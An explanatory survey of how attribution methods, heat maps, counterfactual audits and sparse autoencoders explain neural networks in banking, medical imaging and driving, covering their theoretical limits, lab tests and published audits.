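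Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in absent fields. Two banks could therefore both show "SHAP values" next to a payment and mean quite different things. This is why Sarpong and Commey want anyone who publishes an attribution to state its assumptions.

### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) focuses more closely on the input being explained. It makes many altered copies of that input, runs the model on all of them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies most like the original more heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. The user has to decide how much the copies can differ from the original, and a different choice can produce a different explanation.

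Integrated gradients works with slopes. It starts from a baseline input, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In this formula, f is the network, x is the real input and x′ is the baseline. The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. At each point on the line between them, ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope, or how fast the output changes when only input i changes. The method averages the slopes along the line and multiplies the average for each input by the difference between its real and baseline values. The results add up to the difference between the network's outputs at x and x′, so integrated gradients is complete, as Shapley values are.

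A hospital could apply LIME to a vendor's product without access to its internals, because LIME only requires running the model. Integrated gradients also requires the model's gradients, which in practice means having access to the network itself.

The choice of baseline affects an attribution as much as the method of filling in missing features affects Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Measured from a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets half the credit. Measured from (1, 0), the second input gets all of it, because only that input has changed. Both results are valid because they compare the same output with different baselines.

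With a black baseline, the formula multiplies by the difference between a pixel's value and black, so a black pixel always gets zero, however much the network depends on it. On an X-ray, the attributions can therefore miss the sign of a collapsed lung, which is air around the lung, because air looks dark.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for some purposes, no choice of these settings works.

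The idea is easiest to see in a network with a single input. Suppose a bank's network scores payments using only the amount, with a typical payment of £20 as the baseline. Network A scores £20 at 0.2 and £500 at 0.5, with a steady rise in between. Network B gives the same two scores, but its score climbs to 0.6 at £450 and then falls back to 0.5 at £500. A complete attribution must add up to the difference between the payment's score and the baseline score, so for a £500 payment it gives the amount +0.3 in both networks. If the customer pays £490 instead, network A's score goes down and network B's goes up, and nobody could have predicted the direction of either change from the +0.3.

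With many inputs, completeness fixes only the total, and Bilodeau and colleagues also need linearity to carry the argument through. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear, as Shapley values and integrated gradients are.
- The baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. The £20 payment, for instance, is nowhere near £490.
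- The networks under consideration are flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces joined at corners, like network B. Networks built from the max(0, …) units described earlier easily satisfy this.

A rule might use the attribution to guess how the network behaves near one case, such as whether a small increase in a field would raise or lower the output. The rule has one success rate when the truth is "raise" and another when it is "lower", each measured on the network where the rule does worst. The theorem implies that, for any such rule, these two rates add up to no more than 1. Guessing without the attribution already reaches that total, whether by tossing a coin (one half plus one half) or by always answering "raise" (1 plus 0), so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing.

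Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result, showing that complete and linear attributions can do no better than guessing on two questions that people in all three fields care about. One is recourse, or what a person such as the blocked customer could change to get a different decision. The other is whether a network relies on a spurious feature, such as chest drains.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It guarantees that attributions can mislead for some of the networks a bank or hospital might train, but it does not establish how common those networks are. If a network's output changes almost linearly around the case, an attribution may point the right way. Only tests can establish how often heat maps mislead about real medical networks. The theorem also does not cover how to divide the difference between this output and the baseline's among the features, which is the question complete attributions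 address.

It also doesn't cover methods that are not complete. LIME's attributions don't have to add up to the difference between the network's output for the case and its output for a baseline. Neither do plain gradients, which are the slopes of the output at the case itself. A slope correctly shows the effect of a small enough change, but the change may have to be very small if the network bends sharply nearby, so plain gradients are not a general solution.

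Instead of using an attribution, one can test the network directly, for example by running it on £490 to see whether that amount scores lower than £500. Bilodeau and colleagues show that repeated runs like this can settle a well-defined question to a chosen level of confidence. A developer has time for many runs before release, but a bank has little time while a customer waits at a till. If the customer complains the next day, the bank has more time, and the runs would give the customer the kind of explanation that the EU's Court of Justice suggested.

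Direct testing requires someone to say exactly what to change, which can be difficult. A transaction amount is easy to alter, but to test whether a network relies on the chest drain, a developer needs a convincing X-ray of the same chest without one.

### Inputs that are enough to fix the answer

Some researchers look for a set of inputs that is sufficient for the network's answer, called an abductive explanation, instead of dividing credit among the inputs. As long as the inputs in the set keep their values, the network gives the same answer, whatever the other inputs do within a stated range. The set must also be minimal, so that removing any one input would break the guarantee.

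If the bank in the earlier example blocks every payment that scores above 0.5, then "the card is foreign" is an abductive explanation of the block. The explanation leaves out the address because the score will be 0.8 whatever the address is. This seems clearly better than 0.15 each, but it depends on letting the address vary freely. If the software considered only combinations that occur in the bank's data, a foreign address would guarantee a foreign card, so "the address is foreign" would be sufficient too.

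A program can find such a set by starting with every input fixed and freeing them one at a time. After each step it runs a verifier, software that proves facts about a network, to check whether any permitted values of the freed inputs could change the answer. If they could, the program fixes the input it just freed. It can't test each input separately and then free all the harmless ones together, because two inputs that can't change the answer individually may still change it together.

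*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes that one decision can have several abductive explanations. The order in which the program frees the inputs can affect which one it finds. A minimal set may not be the smallest one. For example, a diagnosis might follow from two lab values together and also from a third on its own.

The method proves that its explanation is true of the network within the stated range, so a separate test of faithfulness is unnecessary. But each check by the verifier is an NP-complete problem, according to *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), so computing time can increase steeply as networks grow.

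In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) explained the decisions of a small network that classifies traffic signs. Their method took about 7 seconds per image and named 322 inputs on average, while an established method took 185 seconds and named 338. It uses quick, cautious estimates of what the network could do, which let it free many inputs at once. Because the estimates are cautious, it may keep some inputs that a slower check would show to be unnecessary. They also produced what they believe are the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a common design for image networks, though on a dataset of tiny pictures.

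Seven seconds is far too slow for a car that replans its path ten times a second, but a developer could wait that long. The bigger problem is the result itself. A person can't take in a list of 322 pixels, except perhaps as a picture, and in the traffic-sign tests the guarantee covered only changes of up to 0.01 in each pixel's value, usually about a hundredth of the brightness scale. That covers slight camera noise, but a sticker, a shadow or a splash of mud changes pixels by much more, and the proof then no longer applies.

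The method suits medical records better, because they contain fewer inputs, each with a name. *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) uses it to check whether a model reaches a diagnosis for the right reasons. The check starts from critical symptoms, which are enough on their own for a doctor to make the diagnosis. For each patient who has them, a program tries to build a sufficient set using only the patient's other data. If it succeeds, the model would have made the same diagnosis on grounds that a doctor might not accept. Accuracy figures don't show this problem, because the diagnosis is correct.

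Sonna and Grastien tried this on simple models, including a single-layer neural network, using public data on breast tumours and heart disease reduced to yes-or-no answers. The models diagnosed all the critical cases correctly, but some of those diagnoses did not depend on the critical symptoms. The check is sound, but the clinical details deserve little weight. Sonna and Grastien extracted the critical symptoms from the training data instead of asking doctors, and they may well have reversed the labels, because their 357 "positive" breast cases match the number of benign tumours in that dataset. To use the method, a hospital would first need its own doctors to list the critical symptoms, and it would need a network small enough for a verifier to handle.

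## Laboratory tests of heat maps on medical images

Researchers have tested heat maps on medical images for several years to find out how often attributions mislead in practice, mostly using chest X-rays and a method called Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM locates disease better than most other methods but far worse than a radiologist, and its misses are hard to interpret.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed their method for convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector fills in a grid of numbers, called a feature map, that records how strongly its pattern appears at each position. The last convolutional layer detects the most complex patterns and still keeps track of where they are, so Grad-CAM starts there:

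1. The software runs the image through the network and takes the score y for one diagnosis, such as a collapsed lung.
2. For every position in every feature map, it calculates how much y would change if the number there rose slightly. These slopes are the gradients.
3. It averages the gradients over each feature map Aₖ, which gives that map a single weight, αₖ.
4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and replaces negative totals with zero: heat map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …).
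5. It stretches the resulting grid to the size of the image and colours it in.

Suppose there are only two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. At a position where their values are 4 and 1, the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and the heat map highlights that position. Where the values are 0 and 3, the total is −0.6, which the method sets to zero, so the doctor never sees evidence against the diagnosis. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative totals because those areas probably belong to other categories, and because the maps located objects less well with the negative totals included.

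The grid in step 4 is coarse, though the heat map's smooth colours hide this. In the networks they used, it has 14 by 14 squares. On a chest X-ray 40 centimetres wide, each square is nearly 3 centimetres wide, which is larger than many early lung cancers.

Grad-CAM is also only an estimate. The averaging in step 3 treats a pattern as equally important wherever it appears, and the gradients describe only small changes. A more direct method, occlusion, covers part of the image and measures how far the score falls, but it has to run the network again for every part. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM produced maps very similar to those from occlusion with a tiny fraction of the computation.

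### Scrambling the network

If a heat map explains what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and drew a new map each time. Grad-CAM maps and plain gradient maps changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network and produces crisp outlines, gave almost the same map even after all the weights were random.

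Adebayo and colleagues used an edge detector, a simple program with no trained network, to produce pictures similar to those convincing-looking outlines. With integrated gradients, the positive and negative values changed, but people could still make out a bird in the map after several rounds of scrambling. The bird's shape remains visible because the method multiplies the gradients by the input.

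Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can memorise but not generalise from. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

A method that fails these checks can't help a developer find faults in a network. Passing is much weaker evidence about a method, because any calculation that reacts to the weights will pass, even a wrong one. The results also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed.

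*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight heat-map methods on networks that detect collapsed lungs or pneumonia in chest X-rays. A method passed if scrambling the network changed the method's map at least as much as switching to a different patient would. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation passed for both diseases, and XRAI failed for both. But XRAI passed a similar test in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024), which used networks that diagnose bone and joint problems. A hospital therefore can't assume that a method that passed in one study will pass on its own network.

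### Comparing maps with radiologists' drawings

The most common test is whether the heat map marks the disease. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding, then compared heat maps from seven methods with those outlines. A separate group of radiologists drew their own outlines as a human benchmark.

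They used two scores, overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the area the two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together. The hit rate, a more lenient measure, is how often the map's brightest point falls inside the radiologists' outline.

Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its hit rate was on average 29% below the human benchmark. It did worst on small or complicated shapes, and Saporta and colleagues suspect that the coarse grid is partly the cause. For lung lesions, the category that includes possible tumours, its hit rate was 66% below the benchmark. But Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on overlap for two findings, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis (lung tissue that has partly deflated).

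A more recent network has not closed the gap. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, applied Grad-CAM to EfficientNetV2-S, using the same collection of X-rays. These are some of the hit rates they report, with the radiologists' figures from the earlier study:

| Finding | Grad-CAM | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 52% | 51% |
| Enlarged heart | 38% | 97% |
| Fluid around the lung | 31% | 72% |
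| Tubes, wires and implants | 27% | 93% |
| Lung lesion | 22% | 85% |
| Collapsed lung | 20% | 100% |
| Average of all ten findings | 38% | 81% |

The collection contains very few images of collapsed lungs, so Grad-CAM's true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 50%. Most of the other gaps are too large to be due to chance.

For an even simpler comparison, Arun and colleagues averaged the radiologists' outlines from their training and validation images into one fixed map, which they used for every patient regardless of the X-ray. For pneumonia, this map scored higher than seven of the eight methods. A map can score quite well by highlighting the places where lung disease usually appears.

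### Two failures that look the same

A heat map may highlight the wrong part of an X-ray because the network used the diseased area but the map fails to show it, or because the network used the wrong area and the map shows this correctly. Saporta and colleagues point out that the score is low in both cases, and also when both the map and the network are wrong.

Depending on whether the heat map or the network is wrong, the developer should discard the map or fix the network. Saporta and colleagues describe rejecting a sound network because of a bad map as their "nightmare scenario".

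Wienholt and colleagues imagine a network that seems to detect fractures. Every X-ray with a fracture carries the letter R, every other X-ray carries an L, and the network uses only the letters. One explanation method correctly highlights the letter. Another highlights bones at random and occasionally highlights a fracture. If researchers ranked the two methods by agreement with radiologists, the random one would rank higher.

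Something similar happened in Arun and colleagues' study. XRAI located both diseases better than the other seven methods, but it failed the scrambling test for both because its maps stayed too similar after scrambling erased what the network had learned.

A heat map can also score badly when both the map and the network are sound. Radiologists asked to mark an enlarged heart naturally outline the whole heart, but a network may need only its edges to judge the size. Wienholt and colleagues use this example to show how two reasonable answers can produce an apparent gap. This effect may account for some of the difference between 38% and 97% in the table.

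Agreement with a radiologist therefore measures how well a map points to disease, not how faithful it is. Even a doctor who needs only the location has better tools. Arun and colleagues trained a separate network to outline collapsed lungs. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.40, while the best heat map scored 0.22. They recommend using such a network whenever people want the location.

Researchers can run an intervention test of a heat map by deleting the highlighted pixels and checking whether the network's confidence falls. They can also start from a blank or blurred image and measure how quickly confidence returns as they restore those pixels. Like independent filling, these tests create unrealistic inputs, so the network may be reacting to a grey square in the middle of an X-ray rather than to the loss of what was underneath.

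### Changing the network or the image slightly

Arun and colleagues also trained the same kind of network twice from different random starting points and compared the heat maps using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. For collapsed lungs, XRAI scored 0.64 and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image, scored 0.18. The networks trained to draw outlines scored 0.98.

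A difference between two networks' heat maps doesn't necessarily mean that either map is wrong, because equally accurate networks can rely on different evidence, and faithful maps should then differ. Arun and colleagues accept that the maps need not match. Still, a hospital would have a practical problem if the heat maps changed after every software update while the diagnoses stayed the same.

Altering the image instead of the network avoids this ambiguity. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) made subtle changes to chest X-rays and brain scans and measured how closely changes in the heat map correlated with changes in the prediction. The best correlation on chest X-rays was 0.25, where 1 would be perfect.

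Zhang and colleagues also tested a commercial vendor's prototype without knowing how it worked. Their alterations reduced its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks sick patients above healthy ones, by 8.6% without affecting the heat map. Two radiologists looked at 270 pairs of X-rays and identified the altered images less than 45% of the time. A doctor would therefore have had no warning from either the X-ray or the map that something had gone wrong. But the alterations were deliberate, so the result does not show how often ordinary noise or a badly positioned patient would have the same effect.

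### What a correct location leaves out

An unchanged map might even have been accurate in that experiment. If the network still used the same patch of lung but processed it differently, an accurate map of the areas it used would not change.

No heat map, however good, shows what the network found in the area it highlights. Suppose a map highlights the bottom of the left lung, and there is fluid there. The network may have responded to the fluid's curved upper edge, the general whiteness of the area, or a tube that a doctor inserted to drain the fluid. All of these produce the same bright patch. Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge that their own network has this problem, even though they built it so that its map shows exactly how much each square of the image contributed.

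Sometimes the highlighted location is enough to explain an error. In one X-ray that the networks wrongly diagnosed as a collapsed lung, all four heat-map methods highlighted a chest tube. Audits have found many such shortcuts. The heat maps helped here because the tube was a separate object that a person could recognise. A shortcut based on a slight difference in contrast between two hospitals' scanners would have been much harder to identify, because the difference affects the whole image rather than one location.

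### Newer networks

Most of these tests used convolutional networks, but many newer systems use transformers, which divide an image into patches and let information pass between all of them. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 attribution methods on a convolutional network, a transformer and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They used ordinary photographs and ten sets of medical images.

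No method was best in every test. SmoothGrad had the best overall rank on the convolutional network but was close to last on the transformer, where Grad-CAM was best. Occlusion was best on CLIP. Grad-CAM was also the best at finding the parts of a photograph that restored the convolutional network's confidence, but it had the worst average rank of the 11 methods on CT scans. A method chosen because it worked well on photographs could easily be a bad choice for a hospital.

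The study's medical results should be treated with some caution. Kowsar and colleagues left out both sets of chest X-rays because the results were unstable, and they enlarged small, low-resolution images for the tests. The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* also shows that, on two of the medical datasets, the convolutional network put almost every image in the same class, which left little for a heat map to explain.

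Vision-language models, which take an image and answer in text, have done worse. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) put medical models of this kind through three tests:

- The map had to overlap with the marked finding more than with boxes that the researchers had shifted or placed at random.
- It had to match radiologists' outlines.
- Covering the patches it highlighted had to affect the model's output.

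Every vision-language model failed at least one test, while ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, included for comparison, passed all three. This is probably the best evidence for heat maps on these older networks, because the tests included an intervention and a check for maps that merely highlight the usual places. It doesn't mean that the maps locate disease as well as a radiologist does.

*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) found that none of 11 existing methods did consistently well on large vision-language models, and that Grad-CAM and integrated gradients did poorly. A new method, MedFocus, did better by running causal tests from outside the model instead of examining its internals. But the study scored methods by their overlap with marked regions, which measures faithfulness only if the model used those regions.

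A radiologist may therefore see two methods produce conflicting heat maps for the same image. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns against the natural reaction of trusting the map that highlights the suspicious mass, because a radiologist who picks the map that matches their own opinion can no longer use it to check the network. The review advises looking at the validation data, reporting the conflict to the vendor and making an independent judgement.

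### Attributions deceived on purpose

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a company that wanted to hide its model's discrimination could do so. Nobody was trying to hide anything in the tests described so far. This study also used tables of personal data, such as a bank might hold, instead of images.

LIME and KernelSHAP run the model on altered copies of a person's record, and the trick exploits the fact that many of these copies look unlike any real record. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell altered records from real ones and built it into a program that applied a biased rule to real records and a harmless rule to altered ones. Volkswagen's diesel cars used a similar trick, with software that reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test.

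One of their datasets covered 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. The biased rule labelled defendants high-risk if they were African-American and low-risk otherwise. The harmless rule used a made-up feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the made-up feature as most important for every defendant in the test set, although the program had classified all of them by race alone.

SHAP was harder to fool. It ranked the made-up feature first for 84% of the defendants, and when the harmless rule used two such features, the deception succeeded for only 67%. When the program was built to fool SHAP, its detector also mistook some real records for altered ones, so the program followed the biased rule in only 91% of cases. But the trick worked equally well when Slack and colleagues changed several of LIME's and SHAP's settings, so an inspector could not defeat it just by adjusting the explanation software.

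They built these programs as a demonstration and did not find one in use. But an outside inspector who can only send records to a company's model should not accept a clean LIME or SHAP chart as proof that the model is fair. Conditional filling, which uses only realistic records, should make the deception harder.

An inspector could more simply ignore the explanations and look at the decisions. The program has to use its biased rule on real people, so an inspector who ran it on real past records and compared the results by race would see the bias. This requires genuine records and knowledge of each person's race, which a bank may never have recorded.

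## Audits that look for what a network has learned

An inspector who suspects a model of racial bias knows which decisions to compare, but a developer whose network fails at a new hospital often doesn't know what might be causing the failure and would like an explanation method to suggest a cause. In most published audits, an ordinary test revealed the fault, and the explanation then helped researchers work out what the network was relying on. The main exception is an audit of skin-cancer classifiers.

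### COVID-19 and the letters on an X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way on similar data. Their 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from websites and figures in scientific papers, while the 112,120 X-rays of other patients came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources, medical or not, to identify the COVID-19 X-rays.

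The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee ruled out some less worrying explanations for the drop. Simpler networks had the same problem, and it persisted when the researchers counted only the Spanish X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

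They turned to explanations only after that, and Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* describes the same order of events. Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the letter that marks the patient's left or right side, which looked different in the two sources. They also highlighted arrows and the edges of the image.

The researchers next trained a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic images by trying to fool a second network. It altered X-rays without COVID-19 to resemble those in the COVID-19 collection, and vice versa. It made the lungs whiter, as the disease does, but it also added or removed letters and arrows. These changes show only how the two collections differ, and a diagnostic network might ignore some of those differences. So the researchers gave the altered X-rays to the diagnostic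 networks, which reliably changed their answers.

Finally, they swapped the letters between X-rays from the two sources. A letter typical of the COVID-19 collection raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 and had a larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, because patients in the two collections had been in different positions.

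The fall in accuracy on the Spanish X-rays had already revealed the fault, but not what a developer should remove from the training images. The heat maps helped identify the letters as a possible problem. An earlier study had already found that networks could detect pneumonia partly from the text on X-rays.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee concluded that hospitals should require explanations before they use such a network, because testing it at other hospitals can miss a shortcut. For example, networks can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, so if more men than women have COVID-19 at both sets of hospitals, a network that relies on sex will pass the test. This is a good argument against relying on outside testing alone, but a heat map might not reveal the shortcut either, because sex affects much of the image. Zhang, Griner and colleagues showed in *Training certified detectives to track down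 the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) that image contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray machine and its settings, can be shortcuts of the same kind.

At least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, according to Imaging Technology News, though it is unclear whether doctors used it on patients or only for research.

### Skin photographs that change the diagnosis

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers meant to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless marks that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps. The audit did not start from a particular suspicion.

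DeGrave and colleagues used a generative network to produce two altered versions of each photograph, one that the classifier rated benign and one that it rated malignant. These counterfactual images show how an input could have differed to get a different output. They trained the generator to change only what moved the classifier's output in the desired direction, so any difference between the two versions should be something the classifier uses.

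Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs without knowing which version the classifier had rated malignant. Between them they went through thousands of images. They said which image in each pair looked more like melanoma, then described the differences in their own words. A fixed checklist would have limited them to faults somebody had already thought of.

The most common difference for every classifier was how dark the mark was, which dermatologists also consider. Depending on the classifier, the output also shifted with hair, brown spots or fine grooves in the surrounding skin, or with a pink tint across the whole photograph. For one classifier, the dermatologists noticed a difference in pinkness in 42% of pairs.

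DeGrave and colleagues then tested the effect of the pink tint directly by shifting the colours of 20,260 photographs. As the counterfactuals had implied, making photographs pinker moved the predictions of the classifier DeepDerm towards benign and those of the app Scanoma towards malignant. The shift resembles the correction digital cameras make for indoor light, so a patient might get a different result by photographing the same mole in another room.

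This is the clearest case of an explanation revealing something nobody had reported and a separate intervention confirming it. The intervention confirmed only the finding about colour, though. DeGrave and colleagues had no reliable way to add or remove most of the other attributes without changing the rest of the photograph, so the findings about hair and skin grooves depend on the generator having worked as intended. The dermatologists could also report only what they could see and put into words.

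The audit was less conclusive about skin tone. In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin consistently made the classifiers more likely to predict malignancy. The generator could have been reproducing either darker skin or poorer lighting, and the images don't show which. An earlier study had found that dermatology networks do worse on dark skin, and the counterfactuals suggested a cause.

Even when a counterfactual correctly shows what a network uses, somebody still has to decide whether the network should use it. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models* covers eight prediction tasks on eye photographs and chest X-rays. It assigns this decision to a panel from several disciplines, because a visible difference may reflect patients' social circumstances as well as their biology.

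### Driving networks that copy the wrong thing

Many driving networks learn by imitation. Engineers record camera footage and a human driver's actions, then train the network to predict the actions from the footage. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that such a network can drive worse when it has more information, because it may mistake something that merely accompanies the driver's action for the cause of that action.

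The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes an example in which two networks learn when to brake from recordings of a driver. Network A's images show the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Network B gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Network A can predict braking from the light without using the road. When it drives the car itself, the light stays off until the car brakes, but the network brakes only once the light is on. Because network B's images don't show the light, it must learn from the road.

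More recordings of the same kind would not expose the fault, because the light predicts braking just as well in all of them. Exposing it requires letting the network drive, preferably in a simulator, or changing what it sees. De Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy of this kind. The network either acts and observes the result or asks an expert what to do, and so learns which inputs cause the expert's actions.

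A heat map that highlighted the dashboard light would probably reveal the fault in network A. Other cases are harder to spot because the network misuses an input it should have. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the "inertia problem", in which a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. A good driver uses speed too, so an attribution that gave speed a high value would not look suspicious. In the related "copycat problem", a network that receives a history of observations learns to repeat its last action. Engineers have needed either a separate fix for each case or an expensive method that repeatedly consults an expert, and the paper describes the problem as unsolved.

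### Removing objects from the road

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested which objects influence Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia. They used image-editing software to remove one object at a time from 210 street scenes in Boston and Singapore, filling each gap with plausible background. This produced 3,062 pairs of original and edited images.

The model produces several possible paths for each image. Panda and colleagues averaged them and measured how far the average path moved after each removal:

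shift = (1/T) × Σₜ ‖p̄ₜ(edited) − p̄ₜ(original)‖

Here T is the number of points along the path, p̄ₜ is the average position at point t, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. The shift is the average distance between the two paths, in metres.

Across all the scenes, the results look fairly sensible. Removing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres on average, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Where software could identify a traffic light's colour, red lights had about three times the effect of green ones.

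The results for individual scenes were much stranger. In one, the most influential object was a tennis racket. In another, a pedestrian who had already crossed the road ranked above one who was stepping into the car's path. Developers would not have thought to test for a tennis racket, so in principle this method can find faults they do not suspect.

It is doubtful that the test found any here. Panda and colleagues ran it three times with different random seeds. Only 39.7% of the objects in a scene's top three stayed there from run to run, and only 5.7% of all objects kept the same rank. Averaging three runs removes some of this noise, but a developer would want many more runs before trying to fix a problem with tennis rackets. Panda and colleagues trust the patterns for classes of object but not the rankings within a scene.

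They also found that 49.3% of removals brought the model's best path closer to the one the human driver took, which they take as a sign that the model does not simply follow the most safety-critical object. They may be right, but random changes to the path would probably also bring it closer about half the time.

Removing one object at a time can also make important objects appear unimportant. If a car faces two red lights and either is enough to stop it, removing either one alone changes nothing. The test conditions were unusual too, since the researchers blanked out every camera except the front one and gave the model a still image.

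The quality of the editing matters too. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested three driving models by removing objects from scenes, using software that also erases the objects' shadows and reflections. They discarded an edited scene if, for example, a vehicle was gone but the red glow of its tail lights remained. They removed only objects that a model's written reasoning had named as relevant. After the removal, the model's new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, but its path did not always follow that reasoning.

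### Splitting a network's activity into features

Counterfactual images and object removal show what a network responds to, but not how it represents those things internally. Single units can respond to several unrelated things. A common theory is that networks represent more concepts than they have units, so each concept is a pattern spread over many units and the patterns overlap. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these patterns.

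Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MEDSAE*, use the standard design. Let x be the list of activity values in one layer of the network under study. The autoencoder turns x into a longer list z, then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = max(0, W₁(x − c) + b)

x̂ = W₂z + c

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of biases. Each entry in z is a feature, and each column of W₂ is the pattern of activity that one feature contributes. Renzulli and colleagues split 512 activity values into 8,192 features. Training adjusts the weights and biases to make this quantity as small as possible:

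L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activity. The second is the sum of all the feature values multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. This term penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once.

Suppose a layer has two units, and the autoencoder has three features with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). To rebuild the activity (3, 3), the autoencoder can use the first two features at a strength of 3 each, for a penalty of 6λ, or the third alone at a strength of about 4.2, for a penalty of about 4.2λ. The error is practically zero either way, so training favours using the third feature alone.

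The objective in this calculation rewards short descriptions of the network's activity. Nothing in the calculation refers to lungs or tumours, so a person or another model has to work out afterwards what each feature means, if anything. The objective also doesn't reward features for affecting the network's output, so researchers have to test that separately.

### How many features anyone can name

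*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. It uses a variant called a Matryoshka autoencoder, whose training objective adds up the rebuilding errors for several nested sets of features. A small set therefore has to rebuild the input reasonably well by itself, and larger sets add detail.

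The language model GPT-4o described nearly all of the 16,384 features, using examples that did and did not activate each one. A language model then used each description to predict which new examples would activate the feature. Only 288 descriptions, or 1.8%, scored above 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Another 46% scored below 0.5, the level of random guessing. One of the best features responded to text about inserting or removing chest tubes, and another to the word "however" in reports.

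The true share of meaningful features may be higher. Bouzid and colleagues did not trust GPT-4o to interpret the X-rays, so they gave it only the text that accompanied each one. It could easily have missed a feature that responds to something visible in the image that the text did not mention.

Renzulli and colleagues did use images. They studied MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and reports, and used Google's medical model MedGemma to name its features. For 21 distinct descriptions, MedGemma could pick out the matching X-rays with more than 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. MedCLIP's original units yielded only two such descriptions. One of the 21 describes a severe collapsed lung together with several lines or tubes. A developer who fears that the network detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs can't use that description to check, because it covers both.

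Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) reported higher figures for CT and MRI scans in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. They asked an AI judge to choose the right description of a feature from five candidates. It chose correctly for 83 of 100 features in one image model and 70 of 100 in another, compared with 20 expected from guessing. But these were the 100 features in each model that responded most consistently to the same organs, and the scans did not include diseased patients. The descriptions covered things a radiologist can see at a glance, such as the type of scan and the part of the body.

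### Changing a feature, and repairing a fault

If a feature's description is right, strengthening the feature should change the output in the way the description implies and change nothing else. Bouzid and colleagues tested this on 7,906 X-ray studies by adding a feature's pattern to MAIRA-2's activity while the model wrote its reports. They chose features whose descriptions had scored well and used a language model to judge the changes.

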